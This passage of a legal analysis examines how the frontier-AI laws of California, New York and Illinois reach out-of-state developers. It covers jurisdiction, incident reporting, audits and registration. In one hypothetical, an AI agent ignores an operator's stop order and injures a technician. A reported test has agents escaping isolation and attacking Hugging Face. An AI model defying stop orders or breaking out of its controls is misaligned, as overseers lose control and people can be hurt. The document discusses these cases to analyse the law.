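New York gives the Tennessee lab the clearest answer of the three states, but the lab could lose its exemption through carelessness. If an employee on a business trip logs in to the model from a Manhattan hotel, the state could argue that the model is operating partly in New York. A court might well dismiss such brief use as trivial, but that would be harder if an employee regularly worked from New York. The lab would therefore be wise to control remote access as well as sales.

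A foreign developer of open weights with less than $500 million in revenue would have no duty to register and would face no civil penalties, so the dispute over whether a download counts as deployment would matter little to it financially.

The company that refuses New York customers probably avoids deploying its model there directly, but other firms could still bring the model into the state. The company would need its reseller to promise to refuse New York customers too, and even then a customer in another state could build the model into a product that New Yorkers use. Neither the block nor the promise would affect the company's position in Illinois or California, where it still sells.

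### Whether one law could apply without another

Law firms have described the reach of these laws differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives the broadest reading, concluding that any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois is subject to that state's law "under its text", and that this covers effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

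That is a sound working rule for a company that sells nationally, but it explains the result poorly. California's law and most of Illinois's contain no territorial test. Users in those states matter because they would give a court a local link if it required one. New York's law does have a territorial test, but it depends on whether the developer has made the model available or the model is operating there, which is not quite the same as whether a determined user can reach it.

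Access is not necessary for coverage either. New York's act covers the lab in the fourth case even though no customer anywhere can use its model. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, written about the December 2025 text, lists making models available to New York residents among the conditions for coverage. The act's scope sentence doesn't mention residents, and under it development in the state is enough by itself. A developer that relied on the article's list could wrongly conclude that the act didn't cover an unreleased model.

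DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) was more cautious, and found it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the New York and California laws. At the time, New York's law still used a test based on computing costs, and its definition of a frontier model included some smaller models trained with the help of a larger one, a technique called knowledge distillation. The March 2026 replacement removed both differences, so a company that falls under only one of the two laws today would do so mainly because of territory or an exemption.

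If courts apply California's text literally, SB 53 would cover every company that New York's act covers, as well as others such as the lab in Tennessee. It would also cover a New York university that trained a frontier model for academic research, which New York chose not to regulate, because SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster. If courts instead require a link to California, a company could fall under New York's act alone, as the lab whose New York team finishes its training would, at least until it released the model in California.

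These cases may be rare now because few companies build such models and most of them sell nationwide, but they could become more common. Only a handful of models exceed the 10^26 threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A larger group of developers is likely to include more that never release their models, publish the weights from abroad, or serve a single industry in a few states.

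### Settled readings and official guidance

The text of New York's act clearly excludes a model with no link to the state and treats selling access directly to customers in New York as deployment there. Other readings are unsettled. Developers have arguments of varying strength, but no court has ruled on them, because the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect and California's has no territorial clause to interpret.

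New York's Department of Financial Services has issued instructions for companies that already know the act covers them. National Law Review reports that the department directs large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and to file summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days after each calendar quarter. According to Infobae, the web page of the department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) explains when the 72-hour deadline for incident reports begins, and that a 24-hour warning to the police or another safety agency doesn't replace the report to the state. These instructions don't help a company decide whether a remote employee or a reseller brings its model into New York. On that question, National Law Review says only that a company's activities and connections "require assessment".

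A DIGIT rule defining "operating" would help, but two authorities will enforce the act. DIGIT can impose the daily fine for failing to register, after notice and a hearing. The attorney general sues over other violations and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review. The attorney general could still sue a developer over an unreported incident even if the developer had persuaded DIGIT that it didn't need to register, because the registration and scope sections have different tests.

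## How courts decide whether a state law reaches an out-of-state developer

Courts in California, New York and Illinois presume that their legislature meant to regulate events inside the state, and they apply a statute to events elsewhere only on good evidence that the legislature intended it. A judge deciding whether one of these laws covers a developer will therefore not rely on the statute's verbs alone. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting statutes, not a constitutional limit, so a legislature can override it with clear enough wording.

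Under the presumption, parties can still dispute how clearly a legislature must say that a law applies outside the state, and which events count as happening inside it. The three states' highest courts have answered both questions somewhat differently, in cases about overtime pay, reinsurance and car repairs.

### Three versions of the presumption

In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the Supreme Court of California considered the claims of three instructors who trained customers of the software company Oracle. They lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked mostly there, but each also spent between 20 and 110 days working in California. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in the state. The instructors also sought overtime pay for weeks worked in other states under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business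 practice. The court rejected that claim because it presumes that a statute doesn't govern events outside California unless the legislature clearly expressed an intent for it to do so, or a court can reasonably infer that intent from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

The only relevant California event in the agreed facts was Oracle's decision, made mainly at its headquarters there, that instructors were not entitled to overtime. The court found this insufficient because adopting a mistaken pay policy is not illegal in itself. The illegal act is failing to pay, and the agreed facts didn't show where Oracle paid the instructors. The court distinguished two earlier cases in which the illegal act, making fraudulent statements to win customers elsewhere, had taken place in California.

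In New York's case, the New York branch of a German reinsurer (an insurer of insurance companies) sued under the state's antitrust statute. It complained that syndicates in the Lloyd's of London insurance market had stopped competing over how they handled claims, because they had handed that work to a single new company, Equitas. Chief Judge Lippman (2012), in *Global Reins. Corp.-U.S. Branch v Equitas Ltd*, dismissed the case because the complaint did not show harm to competition across the world market. He added that the statute would not have reached the arrangement anyway, since the deal was made in London and hurt someone in New York only because the buyer's branch happened to be there. The court would apply the statute to a wholly foreign conspiracy only if there were "a very close nexus" between the conspiracy and injury to competition in New York.

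*Limits on Extraterritorial Reach of State Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) suggested that the decision could matter well beyond antitrust law. But much of the opinion's reasoning depends on the limits Congress has placed on federal antitrust law, and Lippman called the case a rare one that put no new limit on the state statute.

Illinois has the strictest rule about how clearly a statute must say that it applies outside the state. In Avery v. State Farm (2005), drivers from several states sued an Illinois insurer for repairing their cars with parts not made by the cars' manufacturers. They relied on the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which covers trade "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this State". The Illinois Supreme Court found that phrase ambiguous and applied a long-standing rule that a statute has no effect outside Illinois unless its express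 provisions show a clear intent that it should. The court concluded that the act did not cover transactions outside the state.

The court then had to decide where a transaction takes place when parts of it happen in different states. New York's highest court had dealt with a similar problem by asking where the consumer was deceived. The Illinois court thought this too narrow, and asked whether the circumstances of the transaction occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. It said that no formula could settle this and that each case would depend on its facts. Michael Avery lived, crashed and had his car repaired in Louisiana, and dealt only with State Farm's staff there. State Farm had devised its repair policy at its Illinois headquarters, which the court considered relevant but not nearly enough for the Illinois law to apply.

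A contract that chooses Illinois law doesn't settle whether an Illinois statute applies, either. An Illinois appellate court upheld the dismissal of a Consumer Fraud Act claim even though the contracts, which one side said were made and performed in Florida, chose Illinois law. A similar clause in a developer's terms of service would therefore probably do little to bring its conduct under SB 315.

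### The Illinois test applied to online services

The car repair test is hard to apply to a service that runs on remote computers. Illinois courts and others have had to do so mainly under the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written permission before it collects data such as a scan of someone's face. Like most of SB 315, that act has no territorial clause, so the cases about it are the closest guide to how courts may treat SB 315.

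In *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017), a case in the Northern District of Illinois, two plaintiffs alleged that Google Photos made face templates (sets of facial measurements) from pictures that users uploaded. Google argued that it had done nothing in Illinois and that whether the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act applied should depend on where its computers scanned the pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that they lived in Illinois, that the photographs were taken there and uploaded from internet addresses there, and that Google had failed to ask for their consent there. Judge Edmond Chang held that the act does not apply outside Illinois but that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed. Proof that the scanning took place in another state would weaken the plaintiffs' case but not necessarily defeat it.

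Chang was ruling on the complaint, before either side had produced evidence. He wanted to know where the scans happened and whether a person in a photograph might have left Illinois before Google's computers scanned it. He never had to decide the question on a full record, because he ended the case in 2018 after finding that the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury.

Facebook users had more success in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), where Judge Ikuta upheld a lower court's decision to let Illinois users sue as a class over the company's facial recognition software. Facebook had argued that its servers were outside Illinois, so each user would have to prove separately that the events took place mainly in the state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook's Article III Argument*, the court found it reasonable to infer that the legislature had people in Illinois in mind,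 even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Allows Class Action Challenging Facebook's Facial Recognition Technology* explains that, under this reasoning, a violation that occurred when people used Facebook in Illinois would be an Illinois event. National Law Review notes that the trial judge could still break up the class if the question turned out to need an answer for each person. Facebook later settled for $650 million, so the judge did not have to decide whether to do that.

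Companies won a third group of cases, about a research dataset called Diversity in Faces. Plaintiffs sued Amazon, Microsoft and Google for obtaining the dataset, which other organizations had compiled by measuring faces in online photographs. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Washington Court Finds Illinois BIPA Does Not Apply Outside the State* (2022), the plaintiffs in one suit pointed out that they lived in Illinois and had taken and uploaded their photographs there. These facts had helped the plaintiffs in the Google Photos case, but they were not enough here. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that every court to rule on the point found for the companies. The judge in Amazon's case saw no evidence that the company's employees had downloaded or reviewed the dataset in Illinois. Biometric Update's *Google's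 BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the claims against Google in March 2024 because the complaint contained too few facts connecting the company's conduct to Illinois.

The difference seems to be whether the company itself dealt with people in Illinois. Facebook ran a service for its Illinois users, whereas Amazon received a file from someone else. A frontier developer with account holders in Chicago resembles Facebook, while one whose published weights reach Chicago through other people's copies has a much weaker connection to the state. These are all federal rulings, so an Illinois state court may find them persuasive but doesn't have to follow them.

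### What the presumption does to the three AI laws

No court has yet applied the presumption to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The rest of this part is inference from the older cases, except where it cites a commentator.

SB 53 doesn't state its territorial reach, so it probably governs only conduct in California. In the Oracle case, the court confined the state's unfair competition law to California even though that law covered "any" unlawful practice. This limit matters little for companies based in San Francisco, because a company meets or breaks most of SB 53's duties, such as publishing and following a framework, at its head office. The decision Oracle made at its headquarters didn't count because the law regulated what Oracle paid its workers rather than its pay policy, whereas SB 53 also regulates company policy.

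Sales in California are the most likely link between the state and a developer based elsewhere. In its client note *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts expects California to apply the act to companies that sell there and have sufficient contacts with the state. The Oracle opinion supports that expectation because the court repeated that a company operating in many states must ordinarily learn and follow the law of each state where it chooses to do business.

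The hard case is a lab that trains and uses a model only in Tennessee, though the lab would probably win. California could argue that a failure to send an incident report happens where the report is due, at the state's Office of Emergency Services, but then any statute with a filing requirement would escape the presumption against extraterritorial application. The state's better argument is that California courts can infer a statute's reach from its purpose and subject matter, and an engineered pathogen or autonomous cyberattack that began in Tennessee could kill Californians. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally also supports the state. But the Oracle court also said it would avoid a reading that raised serious constitutional questions if the wording reasonably allowed another.

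In New York, the words "in whole or in part" in the RAISE Act largely overcome the presumption that state laws do not apply outside the state. They show that the legislature considered the state's borders and chose to cover models developed and used mostly outside them. The Act also departs from New York's consumer fraud law, which does not cover a scheme devised in the state if the customer was deceived elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies if part of a model is developed in New York, even without any customer.

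The presumption still matters where the clause's verbs are unclear. When the AI agent in Virginia logs in to a computer in Rochester, the words "in part" mean that a partial operation counts, but they don't settle whether this login was one. A developer would cite the reinsurance case and argue that the contact with New York was accidental, like the location of the German company's branch. The state would answer that the antitrust statute in that case had no comparable clause, and that a judge shouldn't use a presumption meant for statutes that don't address their territorial reach to narrow one that does. The state's answer works well for ordinary sales and development, but less well for accidental contacts.

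The presumption against extraterritoriality could make the biggest difference in Illinois. Under Avery, a state statute reaches conduct outside Illinois only if its express provisions show a clear intent that it should. That is a serious obstacle to arguing that the legislature meant SB 315's other duties to reach further because only the registration section includes the words "in this State". Omitting words from a section isn't an express provision. The Consumer Fraud Act's mention of trade "indirectly affecting" Illinoisans was not clear enough, and SB 315's framework, audit and incident sections are even less explicit.

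If the courts then applied the Avery test strictly, the heaviest duties in the act would apply to almost nobody, since hardly any frontier developer is based in Illinois. A San Francisco company with a few percent of its customers in Illinois would have to register, because it deploys a model partly in the state. But if it failed to get a required audit, it could argue that nothing about that failure occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, because its framework, training and safety staff are all elsewhere.

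A court would have good reasons to avoid that result. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, registrants share the cost of administering the whole act, not just the register, and must name a contact for inquiries about the whole act. These provisions suggest that the companies that must register are the ones the legislature meant to regulate generally. The Facebook decision gives a court another way to avoid the result, because it treats the service that Illinois users receive as an Illinois event. A court would most likely adopt a middle reading in which the general duties cover developers that make models available in Illinois, but not the Tennessee lab.

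An Illinois state judge will probably make the choice, because a developer usually can't move a suit by the attorney general to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states. A state is not a citizen of any state for that purpose.

### Personal jurisdiction

A court also needs power over the company it is asked to penalize. Courts in the state where a company is incorporated, or where it has its principal place of business, can hear almost any claim against it. California courts therefore have this power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there. Courts in other states can hear a claim only if the company deliberately sought dealings with the state and the claim arises out of or relates to those dealings.

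The Supreme Court explained when a lawsuit "relates to" a company's activities in a state in Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court (2021). One person had died in a crash in Montana and another had been injured in a crash in Minnesota, both in vehicles that Ford first sold in other states and later owners brought in. Ford argued that it could be sued only where its own conduct had caused the claim, such as the state where it sold the car. The Court disagreed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in Montana and Minnesota, and those activities were closely enough related to the lawsuits.

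The Supreme Court's ruling in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* helps a state whose residents use a model that someone else brought in. If a company sells a model to New Yorkers, and a customer in Ohio uses the same model to attack a New York hospital, the company would have trouble arguing that the New York case is unrelated to its New York business. The ruling helps less with a different model that the company never offered in the state. The Court also did not address isolated sales, and it said in a footnote that internet transactions might raise questions of their own.

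In Illinois v. Hemi Group (2010), Illinois sued a New Mexico company that sold cigarettes over the internet. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the company could be sued in Illinois because it had knowingly shipped cigarettes there. The company had also refused to sell to New York customers because it wanted to avoid lawsuits in that state, and the court took this as evidence that it knew how to stay out of a state. By the same reasoning, a developer that blocks New York accounts and serves everyone else would strengthen its argument against jurisdiction in New York and weaken it in Illinois.

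Briskin v. Shopify (2025) goes further for services that collect data. A Californian bought clothes on his phone from a retailer that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had secretly placed tracking software on the phone and sold a profile of him to merchants. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that he could sue in California because Shopify allegedly knew the phone was there. The panel dropped an earlier requirement that an online platform single out California. The dissenting judge objected that jurisdiction would then depend on where the owner carried the phone.

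The decision binds federal courts in the western states, not California's own courts, and it concerns a privacy claim by an individual. Even so, a foreign developer that runs a chatbot for Californians would find it hard to distinguish its own case, because it handles their requests on its own servers, usually knows roughly where they are, and profits from them.

California and Illinois let their courts exercise jurisdiction as far as the Constitution allows, but New York also requires a claim to fit its long-arm statute, section 302 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules. Under that statute, a court can hear a claim that arises from a company's transacting business in New York or contracting to supply goods or services there. It can also hear a claim over a wrongful act committed elsewhere that injures a person or property in New York, if the company either earns enough revenue from the state,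 or should have expected the effect there and earns substantial revenue from interstate or international commerce.

Selling subscriptions or API access to New Yorkers satisfies the first part, and a suit over a missing safety document for the same model is closely tied to those sales. The part about injuries fits a RAISE Act suit poorly, because failing to file a disclosure statement injures no person and damages no property. That part would help the victims of a disaster, but they can't sue under the act.

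A company must contest jurisdiction at the start of a case or lose the objection. National Law Review's *Biometric Data Claims against Google Survive* found it striking that neither the judge nor the parties in the Google Photos case had discussed jurisdiction, although a court in the same district had dismissed a face-scanning suit against Facebook for lack of it a year earlier. The Facebook class action went ahead in California, where the company is based and the objection would have failed. A state attorney general would normally sue in the state's own courts, and so can't count on avoiding the objection by suing where the company is based.

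### A foreign open-weight developer with no American assets

Suppose a company in Paris that earns $800 million a year in Europe trains a frontier model and posts the weights on a public website under a free license. It has no American office, staff, customers or bank account, and it ignores all three laws. Thousands of Americans, including some in each of the three states, download the model.

New York has the best case based on statutory wording, because copies of the model are running there. In California and Illinois, the presumption against extraterritoriality would probably protect the company, because it did all its work in France and its only link to either state is other people's downloads.

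New York would then have to show that its courts have power over the company, but its case is weak. In J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro (2011), a British manufacturer had sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor. At most four reached New Jersey, where one injured a worker. The Supreme Court found no jurisdiction in New Jersey because the manufacturer had sought business in the United States in general, not in New Jersey specifically, although the justices in the majority didn't agree on a single reason. The Paris company has not sold anything to anyone in America. The Shopify reasoning doesn't apply either, because the company doesn't run the copies or receive data from them.

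Other facts could change this result. The license might count as a contract to supply something in New York, especially if the company also sold support to New York firms. The company might have uploaded the weights to a hosting service based in New York or promoted the model at events there. New York could not combine the company's contacts with all fifty states, because federal courts may do that only for claims under federal law. A federal safety statute could therefore reach the company more easily than any state statute could.

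If the company didn't respond, a New York court could enter a default judgment against it for the act's penalties. When the state tried to collect, the company could still argue that the judgment was void because the court lacked jurisdiction. But if it contested jurisdiction in New York and lost, it would be bound by that ruling.

Collecting in France would be harder still. The Constitution generally requires American states to honor one another's judgments, but it doesn't bind French courts. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce a foreign government's penalties, as distinct from a debt or damages owed to a private person. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in Huntington v. Attrill (1892), asking whether a law punishes an offense against the public or gives a remedy to an injured person. Penalties under these acts punish offenses against the public. In Illinois, for example,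 the money goes into a state fund.

The judgment would matter mainly if the company later wanted to do business in America. A New York judgment can remain enforceable for 20 years and usually earns 9 percent interest a year, so the state could still pursue the debt if the company opened an American office or signed up American customers, whose payments the state could try to intercept. The state might also try to collect through banks. In Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda (2009), New York's highest court allowed a judge with power over a bank to order it to hand over a debtor's property held abroad. Five years later, in Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered Bank, the same court refused to let creditors use a bank's New York branch to freeze accounts at its foreign branches, which rules out much of this approach.

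The three laws are close to unenforceable against a company that intends to stay out of the American market, even where their wording covers its model. American courts can easily reach the companies that post the model's weights or build products on them, but none of the three laws holds those companies responsible for the model, because they did not train it.

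## Duties that extend beyond the state once a developer is covered

One customer in New York is enough to bring a model under the RAISE Act, but most of the duties that follow concern how the company tests, secures and uses the model, and most of that work happens outside the state. The same is true of Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53.

A hypothetical company has its headquarters in San Francisco, $2 billion in annual revenue and no staff in New York or Illinois. It sells access to model A nationwide from servers in Virginia. Its San Francisco staff use an unreleased model, B, through the same servers.

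### Frameworks, reports and public statements

Anyone in the world can read a covered developer's frontier AI framework on its website. The framework covers how the developer secures unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model, wherever the weights and the managers are.

Because a state can penalize a company for breaking the company's own framework, a lapse in Virginia can violate New York law. Suppose the framework promises that two people will approve any copying of A's weights, and a site manager in Virginia copies them without a second person's approval. New York's attorney general could sue over that breach even if nobody in New York noticed any effect.

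Model B has no link to New York, so the company could break its promises about B without breaking New York's law. Illinois's framework duty isn't limited to models with a link to the state, so the company would have to rely on the presumption against extraterritoriality to argue that the duty doesn't cover B. California's authority over both models is hard to dispute because the company makes its safety decisions there.

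The transparency report is due by the time the company deploys a new model, and the statutes don't specify where the deployment has to be. If the company releases the model in Japan a month before releasing it in America, Illinois's text requires the report by the Japanese launch. New York's act would not require a report until the model had some link to the state. Illinois's text also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which New York's does not.

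Both states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban has no territorial wording of its own, so it could cover such a statement in an executive's speech in London, unless the executive made it in good faith and it was reasonable.

### Internal use, audits and employees

Section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models, regardless of which office uses them. New York's regulator would therefore receive summaries of risk assessments covering use by staff in San Francisco. National Law Review reports a 30-day rule, under which the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30. A company that wants a different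 schedule in New York needs the regulator's agreement, while Illinois lets the developer specify a reasonable schedule.

The act would not cover B while it had no link to New York, so the state might never receive a summary about it. Yet B could be the more dangerous of the two. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that AI labs often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

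Illinois's audit duty probably extends furthest into a company's work outside the state. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which contains the framework, transparency-report and internal-use duties and the ban on false statements. Because Section 10 requires a company to follow its framework, the audit has to examine what the company did, and for this company that means its conduct in San Francisco and Virginia.

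The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may protect its secrets by limiting note-taking or copying, or by requiring the auditor to read the material on company premises, so an audit under Illinois law could take place entirely in California. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

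The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material deviation from Section 10, with the company's reasons. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Customers and regulators in the other 49 states could also read the published versions.

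On paper, employee protection reaches further beyond the state than the other Illinois duties, but it is perhaps the hardest to enforce there. The act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't require them to work in Illinois. The company must tell these employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at "any workplace" it maintains and informing remote staff, or by sending each employee a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. Read literally, the posting option would require the company to post a notice of Illinois rights in San Francisco and Virginia even though it has no Illinois workplace.

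Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting safety concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

Section 25 of SB 315, which sets the act's main penalties, doesn't list retaliation or a missing notice as violations that lead to a fine. The act also gives employees no right to sue. An employee in Illinois could still rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact. A safety researcher in San Francisco would do better under California's rules, because an Illinois court following the Avery decision is unlikely to apply Illinois law to how a California employer treats someone working in California.

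### An accident at a Virginia data center

Suppose the company uses an AI agent running on A to manage equipment at the Virginia data center. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the agent keeps working after an operator orders it to stop, and it restores power to a cabinet that a technician is repairing, burning her. The company's engineers know all of this by 9 a.m.

The accident probably counts as a critical safety incident, because the definition includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Neither New York's nor Illinois's act defines "loss of control", so the company might argue that the event was a malfunction, which, as National Law Review notes, does not automatically qualify. The ignored stop order makes that argument difficult. The definition doesn't specify where the injured person must be.

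| | New York | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Date in this example | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, March 16 |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority within 24 hours | An appropriate authority within 24 hours | An appropriate authority within 24 hours |
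| Same accident, but the agent runs on B | No report, because B has no link to the state | Report due as written, though the company could invoke the presumption | Report due |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. In practice, a national company will have to gather the facts in time for New York and Illinois, long before its California report is due.

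In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's period can start when the company has grounds for that belief or when it determines that an incident has occurred, so National Law Review advises against waiting for an internal investigation to reach a determination. Both states let the company amend its report later.

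The 24-hour warning applies only if the danger is imminent. If the agent still controlled the power supply and other technicians were at risk, the company would have to warn an authority, most likely the police or fire service in Virginia, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

The company would have to report the accident to regulators in New York, Illinois and California. If the danger had passed, the three laws would not require it to tell anyone in Virginia, which has no frontier AI law, though ordinary workplace-injury rules might. In New York and Illinois, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description of it. Neither state requires the location, so regulators there would learn it only if the company included it in the description.

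The accident would not have been reportable under that part of the definition if the technician had stepped away in time, because the loss of control would have hurt nobody. A theft of A's weights from the Virginia servers that hurt nobody would not qualify either, however serious its consequences might be later. The 24-hour rule has the same gap because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened.

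The exception is a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt. New York's statute requires materially increased risk only for this kind of incident, though Mondaq includes that condition in the definition of catastrophic risk.

An event in July 2026 shows how hard it could be to decide whether the deception test requires a developer to report an incident. According to Narayan, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking out of isolation clearly defeats a control, but it isn't necessarily deception. The exclusion for tests might not apply,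 since a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make agents deceive their developer.

If the company in the Virginia example reported to none of the three states, each could treat the failure to report as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in each state, so the company could owe up to $3 million. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to file the same reports but would not face these penalties.

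### Registering in New York and Illinois

New York's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That gave large developers about seven weeks to file their disclosure statements.

The registration statement must also identify the company's owners, wherever they live. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent, so most such companies would have nobody to name. A company that goes public would therefore disclose much less to the state than it did when private, although federal securities filings would make up for some of that.

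Registered developers also pay for the administration of these laws. New York's Department of Financial Services divides the direct and indirect costs of administering its act among large developers. Illinois's emergency management agency charges developers its estimated cost for the current year plus any shortfall from earlier years. Both statutes call for "pro rata" shares but do not specify whether costs are divided by revenue, by number of models or equally among companies. Each state also publishes a list of registered developers, which lets the public and rival firms see who has not registered.

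The radio station WRFA reported in September that Governor Hochul had appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him DIGIT's first full-time employee. Staff from the Department of Financial Services, the state's technology office and its homeland security and emergency services division had already been preparing for the launch. The new research center at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026), so New York may examine them more closely than the statute requires.

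A second New York team, Attorney General Letitia James's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, will bring lawsuits. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head it. The unit will also help enforce state laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images, and will provide technical expertise to other investigations. EconoTimes reported in mid-November that hiring was under way.

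The two offices will not automatically have the same information. In New York, a developer reports an incident to DIGIT alone, and DIGIT must consider passing the report to the attorney general but doesn't have to pass it on. In Illinois, the developer sends its report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Illinois gives the agency most of the practical work. The agency must set the form of the disclosure statement, collect the fees, publish the list and, in consultation with the attorney general, set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Both states let members of the public report suspected incidents, and neither act limits this to residents, so a bystander in Virginia could report the data center accident to New York.

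### What happens to a company that does not register

The registration sections in New York and Illinois are worded like a ban, so a reader might conclude that an unregistered company must withdraw its model.

The remedies are much weaker than that wording suggests. A full year of the $1,000 daily fine comes to $365,000, which is 0.073 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.02 percent for the hypothetical company, which earns $2 billion. The fine would take about two years and nine months to reach the $1 million maximum for a first violation of the act's other duties, and more than eight years to reach the $3 million maximum for a later violation. Even so, refusing to register wouldn't save much money, because the company would still owe its share of the regulator's costs on top of the fine.

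Neither regulator has express power to block a model, order its removal or tell customers to stop using it. A company also does not need either regulator to approve its filing before it can operate. Registration therefore differs from a license, which an agency can refuse or revoke. A company that files an accurate statement and pays its share has met the requirement, regardless of the regulator's opinion of its models.

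A court might still order an unregistered company to stop selling its model. Both acts preserve remedies under existing law, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that persistently breaks the law. The attorney general could argue that selling a model every day without the required filing is persistent illegality. A judge would more likely order the company to register than to stop serving New York customers, since registering would cure the violation. An injunction would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

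The pressure to register is probably mostly reputational. A company that advertises its commitment to safety would not want to be missing from a public list that includes its competitors, and a business customer might ask why it was missing.

### Sharing reports with other states

Only three states will receive these reports directly, although the risks they describe could affect any state. Virginia, where the accident happened, would depend on another state's willingness to share the information.

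Narayan argues that New York could exchange confidential reports about frontier AI with other states without a new law, using a platform that financial regulators already have and that could serve as a secure channel. The idea suits New York in particular because the state put DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

New York's statute supports the proposal. DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to "other governmental entities," a phrase the act does not limit to New York agencies. In deciding whether to share them, DIGIT must consider factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate with other governments. It could therefore forward the report on the data center accident to Virginia. It could also forward summaries about A's internal use, which might give a state without its own law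 some warning before anything went wrong.

New York could share what it receives through the platform, but Illinois and California might need new legislation to do the same. Illinois's agency and attorney general may send reports to the General Assembly, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies". This permission does not extend to other states, and it covers only incident reports, not internal-use summaries. California's act names the same recipients.

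Confidentiality is the main difficulty. New York exempts the reports from its own public-records law, including any copy that DIGIT sends to another government. But the exemption does not bind Virginia, whose own records law would determine whether a journalist or competitor could obtain its copy. A secure platform protects a report from hackers in transit, but not from a lawful records request after it arrives. DIGIT must also take reasonable precautions to limit access to internal-use reports to authorized personnel, which becomes harder with each additional state. Before sending anything sensitive, New York would need to check the recipient's exemptions and perhaps get a written agreement on how the recipient will handle the report.

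## How national developers comply, withdraw or lobby

A company that sells a frontier model across the country will fall under all three laws on January 1, 2027. It can meet them with one company-wide program, run a separate program for each state, stop serving a state whose law it dislikes, or lobby for a single national law. Lobbying doesn't excuse a company from complying in the meantime, so several large developers do both.

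### One program or several

California's framework section, which New York and Illinois copied, makes it awkward for a developer to publish a separate framework for each state. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the published framework "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". A company could post a different edition in each state, but customers, journalists and three attorneys general would compare them. If the company promised in its New York edition that two people would approve any copying of a model's weights, and in its California edition that only one would, it would still need two approvals every time, because the same weights serve customers in both states.

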